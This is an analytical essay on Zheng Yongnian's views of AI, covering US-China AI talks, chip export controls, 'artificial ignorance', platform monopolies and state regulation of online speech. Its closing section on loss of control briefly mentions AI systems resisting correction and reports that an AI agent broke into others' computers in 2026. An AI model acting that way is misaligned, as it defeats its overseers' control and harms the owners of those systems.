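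It is also unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this summit was separate from the dialogue that officials had promised. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's (2026) column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri proposed that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

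Zheng can fairly claim he was right to expect dialogue to continue despite the rivalry. But the talks resemble nuclear diplomacy more than he hoped, with a crisis line and a promise about military use. There has been less visible progress on his preferred subject, what each country could learn from the other's way of governing AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

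### Decoupling and the chip alliance

Zheng gave his fullest recent statement on the economic side of the rivalry in a speech to IPP's annual conference on 23 August 2026, which Huxiu published. He argued that the American and Chinese economies fit together too well to separate. America is strong in basic research, finance, software, farming and energy, while China turns research into products and manufactures them. He warned that politicians who force the two economies apart will hurt both countries and the rest of Asia.

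As evidence, he said that China had still exported about $420 billion of goods directly to America in 2025, despite years of tariffs. He took this as proof that American efforts to bring manufacturing home had failed. But those exports were about a fifth lower than in 2024, according to Chinese customs figures. Trade on that scale is far from full decoupling, yet such a drop in one year suggests that governments can separate the two economies further than he acknowledges.

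Zheng thinks American companies have invested so much in AI that they badly need places to use it, and that America has too few because it has lost much of its industry. So they look to Japan, Europe and other rich economies, through what he called the "chip alliance" and "Silicon Peace". The second phrase refers to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. If the companies don't find enough good uses, the American AI bubble could burst, which worries him because so much of the country's growth depends on AI.

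By contrast, he thinks China's open and cheap models are better suited to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He thinks those countries could also help solve the larger problem of the imbalance between China and America. China has tried to fix it by consuming more and America by producing more, but in Zheng's view neither has succeeded. If both helped poorer countries grow, those countries would earn more and could buy what China and America make. He compared this to the Marshall Plan, and to Henry Ford's idea of paying workers enough to buy his cars. According to Huxiu's summary of the speech, he concluded that the two countries could complement each other in AI, and that an exclusive chip alliance was unlikely to succeed.

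The alliance has grown since then. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China's foreign ministry replied that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, China News Service reported. Zheng may still be right, because keeping ten governments to the agreement will be harder than signing it when their companies are losing Chinese customers. But his explanation, that America is looking for markets, omits the motive American officials usually give, which is to keep the most powerful chips away from a military rival.

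In an interview with Feng Xue (2026), *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* ("What difficulties does China face in competing with America on AI?"), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes how the controls have changed across three administrations. Trump's first administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. Joe Biden's targeted everything China would need to build leading models, from chip design software to fast memory. Trump's second has made AI part of its wider technology diplomacy.

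In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in return for 25% of the revenue. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions again just before the Shenzhen summit. American negotiators had kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington evidently believes it can discuss safety with China while restricting its access to chips. Xiao thinks new restrictions just before a dialogue make it harder for the talks to achieve anything.

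The controls can delay China's progress even if America cannot wall off AI. Zheng's point about technology that spreads easily applies to models and research papers, but much less to advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, using machines that are even harder to copy. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (2026), in *各国须跳出将AI视为一场竞赛的思维* ("Countries must stop thinking of AI as a race"), report a claim by Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, that the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers the controls essential if America is to stay ahead. Zheng wrote in 2025 that China could not make the most advanced chips. Even a delay may be valuable when models are improving as fast as they are now.

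Babic and Wong, who both teach at the University of Hong Kong, disagree with Miller and Amodei. They compare AI to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone does better with the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the rabbit. Babic and Wong think both countries can gain by cooperating, because one country's use of a model does not stop the other from using it. Their argument fits Zheng's view of trade and medicine better than it fits military power, where one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

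Cai makes a different argument against going further. She says that if America puts more pressure on Chinese models, Chinese companies will stop trying to catch up with America's closed models and instead compete worldwide through open ones. There are already signs of this. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China casts its ‘open-source’ AI net* reports that 39 countries are in the open-source initiative that Xi promoted in Shanghai in July 2026.

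Poorer countries may find Chinese AI harder to use than Zheng suggests. In *分化的南方* (2026) ("A divided South"), a report on how developing countries govern AI, Cai and Guan Hang argue that access to computing power and chips determines who can take part at all. Even a free model needs chips to run, and China has few advanced ones to spare.

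## What does he fear AI will do to thinking, society and government?

Zheng fears that people will let AI think for them until they can no longer think for themselves, and that the few who control the technology will then rule everyone else like a flock. He set this out in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in April 2025, and in 2026 he used it to attack technology companies. So far the evidence that AI weakens thinking is mixed. His main remedy is a stronger state, and he acknowledges the danger this brings but does little to prevent it.

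### Artificial ignorance

In a 2025 article, Zheng defines "artificial ignorance" as the harm people do to their own intellect through widespread and unrestrained use of AI and related tools. He distinguishes it from intellectual disability, which nobody chooses. The tools include social media, and much of the article is about influencers and online anger rather than chatbots.

Zheng argues that AI tools do more damage to people's thinking the easier they are to get and the more often people use them, whereas the usual worry about a new technology is that the poor will miss out on it. He therefore thinks the worst inequality AI creates will be in intelligence, rather than in jobs or income.

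In June 2026 he told the Greater Bay Area Review, a Chinese commentary account, that this was already happening. Young people who rely on AI from the start, he said, may hand over their thinking before they have learned how to think, and many people can't finish a long article without asking for a summary. He argued that earlier inventions, from the plough to factory machines, took over physical labour and left people time for better things, but AI takes over mental work too.

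He also calls AI a "man-made god", because it shapes what people are. He says Greek philosophy, Christianity and the Enlightenment each changed the idea of a human being after long disputes and sometimes wars, whereas people now happily use ChatGPT and DeepSeek and nobody argues. This claim is odd, because there is a loud public argument about AI and he takes part in it.

The 2025 article offers little evidence about how AI affects thinking. It cites nine works, two of them novels, and none is an experiment on learning or memory. Randomised trials of AI tutors are a better test, but the results reported in 2026 conflict. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That would move an average pupil to roughly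 the 60th percentile. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at an American university, across 30 instructors, and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. A third trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were similar without the tutor, which pupils seldom used.

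The result from Sierra Leone counts against Zheng's general rule that more access means more harm, although Google was testing its own product. The American university result is the kind of harm he predicts. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, and how people use the tool probably matters more than how often. Stronger pupils gained most there, so AI may widen gaps in ability even where nobody's ability declines. Zheng worries most about people who grow up with AI, and eight weeks of lessons or a university course can't show what happens to them.

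### The shepherding society

Zheng traces artificial ignorance to four features of how AI is organised:

- **Concentrated capability.** A few large companies in a few countries, above all the United States, hold most of the technology. He thinks earlier industrial revolutions spread more widely.
- **Centralised control.** Governments and platforms decide how people may use AI. He thinks security makes this unavoidable.
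- **Monopolised commercial use.** A small number of influencers take most of the attention and money online, and will sell any idea that people believe, including lies.
- **Scattered users.** Everyone else is online but alone. People exchange messages without really communicating, and they follow influencers as they might follow a cult.

Together these produce a steep hierarchy, though it looks flat because anyone can post. Those at the top own the tools and set the rules, and those at the bottom are too isolated and too angry at one another to resist. Zheng calls this a "shepherding society" (牧羊社会), in which a few people are the shepherds, AI is the sheepdog, and most people are the flock. The Bible and the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese work on government, also compare ruling to herding, and Zheng notes that in both the comparison meant rulers should treat the people well.

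He gives three reasons why AI can play the sheepdog. The technology is improving fast, people (including intellectuals) are making themselves more foolish, and AI is destroying the institutions that used to protect individuals, with no proof yet that it can build new ones. He says that social media powered by AI have largely killed traditional democracy in America. His source is a newspaper essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but in the headline he cites, the end of democracy is only a possibility.

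This revises his 2008 view that the internet strengthens state and society together. He now says AI distributes power with "absolute" inequality, within and between countries. His opinion of the online public has fallen too. In the Sun Zhigang case, angry people on the internet got an unjust system abolished, but the 2025 article describes social media users as a "flock that can talk". Zheng's remedies depend on governments being able to distinguish such a flock from citizens with a grievance, but he never says how they should do it.

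### Technology oligarchs

Zheng's June 2026 essay, *AI时代，我们正经历前所未有的人文危机* ("In the age of AI, we are living through an unprecedented crisis of the humanities"), repeats much of the dialogue but says more about who owns the technology. Zheng argues that monopolists once had to own the oil field or the steelworks, but data, algorithms and computing power have no physical borders, so a platform can monopolise them by acting as a siphon. Each use strengthens the platform and makes its users more dependent on it.

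Zheng's siphon metaphor describes data better than computing power. He is wrong about computing power because it comes from chips in buildings, and governments can stop a shipment of chips. That is why American export controls work, to the extent they do.

Zheng lists the conditions that once let governments break up monopolies: a monopoly had plainly formed, there was a large middle class, wider voting rights had put some distance between politicians and capital, the press could expose abuses, and unions were strong. He says all of these have weakened, but the first has not, since he also says that monopoly is more concentrated than ever. The others describe Western democracies, and China has shown that a government can act without them. In April 2021 its market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance. This leaves open who will restrain a state strong enough to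 do that.

He thinks even a willing government would not know what to do. Breaking up a platform might paralyse it, while forcing it to open up might draw in more users and strengthen the siphon. This worry about opening platforms is in tension with his enthusiasm for open-source AI. The two can be reconciled, although he doesn't make the argument, because opening a platform brings more people into the company's system, while publishing a model's weights lets people take a copy and leave. He also describes DeepSeek as the second bank that ended a monopoly, which suggests that the oligarchs are less secure than the June essay makes them sound.

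Zheng therefore treats the digital economy as a political matter. He separates the economic question of how much AI produces from the political question of who controls it, and writes that an economy run by oligarchs will lead to politics run by oligarchs. He thinks some small countries already exist in name only, because platforms have taken over their information, data and culture. Within countries, he thinks social classes that bargain with one another may give way to a small group that controls AI and a majority that can no longer resist.

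### A Leviathan for the internet

In the 2025 article, governments have the main responsibility for preventing this. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a powerful state to escape disorder, and later liberals asked how such a state could leave people free. Zheng thinks the online world may have to follow the same order, with a Leviathan first and democracy afterwards.

His first remedy is for governments to accept this responsibility and pass laws that define irrational speech, hate speech and online violence. The second is to make platforms review content, remove what is harmful and punish users who spread it. He says companies won't do this without pressure because they pursue profit. The third is for governments and platforms to monitor speech in real time and use AI to catch dangerous material early. The last is education. Public campaigns and workshops can start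 teaching people to judge what they read, but he thinks schools need radical reform because they still prepare children for a world without AI.

Zheng warns governments against "selective regulation", which would punish some extreme opinions and encourage others by sparing them. He asks governments to protect free speech and judge rationally. He does not propose an independent court, a right of appeal or a public record of what officials remove, any of which would make selective enforcement harder to hide. Officials' self-restraint is unlikely to be enough, because "irrational speech" is so broad that it could cover public fury over a death in custody. A system that flagged emotional posts within minutes might have suppressed the Sun Zhigang story. In his 2008 book, Zheng found that the state tolerates "voice" and represses "exit", which is another reason to expect selective regulation.

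Other Chinese scholars worry more about the power of those in control. Luo Biliang (2025), in *利维坦* ("Leviathan"), describes a system at the Hangzhou Asian Games that merged three million spectators' health codes, purchases and movements into digital profiles. It could warn of dangerous crowding and use coupons to steer people elsewhere. Luo, an economist in Guangzhou, accepts that societies need powerful systems against large risks, but he wants the algorithms to be transparent. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2026), in *智人性与加速问题* ("Sapiensity and the problem of acceleration"), goes further and proposes preventing *any* excessive concentration of social power, though he admits that the idea is utopian. Zheng's plan, by contrast, would take power from companies and concentrate it in the state.

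In September 2026 he told Zhu and colleagues that only national legislation can restrain AI. Families are too weak to face the platforms, he said, and society cannot rely on self-discipline, so the law has to set a minimum that families and schools can build on. By then China had already committed to drafting an AI law, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century. The essay opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation because lawmakers who start from a list of fears tend to treat every kind of AI as the same.

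Zheng also wants looser rules, which is compatible with these demands in industry but conflicts with them over chatbots and media. He told the same reporters that AI is still scarce in dangerous work such as coal mining and repairs at height, and overused in places where it does not belong. A government could loosen the rules for the first and tighten them for the second. But duties to review content weigh most on consumer products, including agents like the one made by Manus, whose departure he regrets. In the interview that Sinification republished, he also said that China needs to relax regulation so that more people can tell its stories in their own ways, such as through dramas and games. Constant monitoring for irrational speech would make that difficult.

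### An independent knowledge system

Zheng also expects people who rely on AI to end up thinking alike. In the Sinification interview he blames what developers "feed" their models. Scientists, including Chinese ones, publish their best work in English, and Chinese social scientists explain their own country with Western theories. A model that learns from this material will repeat those theories. DeepSeek is a success, he says, but it produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT, so relying on it does not free China from what he calls intellectual colonisation. In the June essay he writes that if everyone drew on a single model through a brain implant, each person would become a "breathing USB stick".

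He gives no measurements, and in saying "the same way" he overlooks a large difference in how Chinese and American models answer questions about Taiwan, which arises because Chinese companies must test their chatbots' political answers. His argument is stronger for underlying concepts, such as the assumption that state and society are opponents, which a model could easily pick up from Western textbooks.

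Zheng says in the interview that the content of Chinese and American AI will grow more alike, especially under open-source conditions. The open-source policy he recommends would therefore, by his own account, speed up the convergence he fears. His August 2026 speech described the two countries' AI as taking opposite routes, but this doesn't contradict the interview because he was referring to prices and customers.

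His answer is an independent knowledge system, a social science with concepts drawn from China's own experience. Chinese scholars would keep Western methods but set aside theories that don't fit China. His examples are Mao, who built a revolution in the countryside when European Marxists expected it in the cities, and the anthropologist Fei Xiaotong, who used Western methods in *Peasant Life in China*. The improved scholarship would then provide better material for training AI models.

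Many universities claim to have already built an independent Chinese knowledge system, but Zheng says they are "talking to themselves", and that some economics books have merely replaced "Western" with "Chinese" in the title. What appears to be his book on the subject has a section on nine signs that China's knowledge system lacks a standing of its own, according to the contents page listed by Joint Publishing (2025). He wants work that foreigners will read, understand, accept and pass on, and he thinks ideological language makes this harder.

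Sinification's editor mentions two Chinese critics of the wider movement. The international relations scholar Yan Xuetong uses traditional Chinese thought in his own theory but rejects the idea of a "China school" in his field as political vanity. The economist Zhang Weiying attributes the tendency to a "resentment complex". Neither was replying to Zheng, who shares some of Yan's impatience but disagrees with him about whether a theory needs to be identified with a country. If Western theories explain China badly, scholars anywhere have a reason to replace them, and a good replacement should work outside China too. Zheng could reply that people who know Chinese history well are the most likely to notice where a theory fails.

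Official support makes Yan's suspicion harder to dismiss. Sinification's editor notes that Xi Jinping has praised philosophy and social science as the basis for Chinese frameworks of knowledge. Zheng gave his May 2025 speech on AI and knowledge at a forum on building such frameworks. He drew a sharp division of his own there, telling the audience that Western thought divides the world into opposites, such as democracy and autocracy, while Chinese thought sees yin within yang.

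### What he would leave to people

In that speech Zheng sorted social science into three kinds of knowledge. Empirical research (形而下, literally "below form") tests claims against data. Philosophy, ethics and religion (形而上, "above form") deal with values and meaning, which nobody can test that way. The third kind, between these two, is the big concepts that guide research, such as Marx's class or Weber's bureaucracy. He thinks AI can do the empirical work faster and more accurately than people, but can hardly produce the other two kinds, because it builds on knowledge that people already have.

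Zheng concludes that AI could take over most of today's social science. He doesn't seem to regret this much, since he thinks many scholars use complicated methods to prove common sense. He complains that students learn to apply Marx's concept of class without asking how Marx discovered it.

The argument does not establish a permanent limit, because Marx also built on what others had written, and Zheng does not explain why a machine could never combine old ideas into a new concept. In 2025 he limited the claim to the technology of the time. The June 2026 essay says more bluntly that AI has no judgement and can only execute. It tells young people to do what AI cannot and to avoid teaching AI their jobs.

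By September he was drawing the line elsewhere, telling Zhu and colleagues that people should keep some tasks for themselves however capable AI becomes. He said people prove that they exist by brushing their teeth, getting dressed and cooking. This position is easier to defend because better technology can't refute it. Cooking can matter to a person's life even if a robot cooks well, though this doesn't address how people will earn a living.

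### Loss of control

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI usually fear that a capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute there, said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of it replacing humanity and causing extinction has always existed, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

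Zheng touches on this danger without analysing it. In his 2025 article, he asks whether the sheepdog might become the shepherd, then moves on to governments and speech. In September he said that taming his "technological Leviathan" means making it do what people want. That is close to what engineers call alignment, but his examples of failure were people addicted to AI content or letting AI think for them. In the June essay, he mentions alignment only to complain that the "tech right", his label for Americans who want faster development and fewer rules, treats philosophy as an "alignment tool".

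He also told Zhu and colleagues that safety is "not a direction". He said it only means that nothing goes wrong, and that the world has not agreed on what AI is for. He is right that a safe technology can still serve a poor purpose. But people can only choose a direction if they keep control of AI, so safety has to come first even for someone who cares mainly about AI's purpose.

Zheng's fears are closest to a slower version of the danger, in which people give up control themselves. In an October 2026 interview that DoNews published in Chinese, Harari says AI need not seize power, because people may hand over important decisions for the sake of efficiency, competition or convenience. Artificial ignorance would make this more likely, since people who have stopped thinking cannot check what a machine decides for them. Better education might help with that, but it would do little to stop an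 agent from breaking into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. A national law could require companies to test and contain such agents, but Zheng did not say in September what his law should include.
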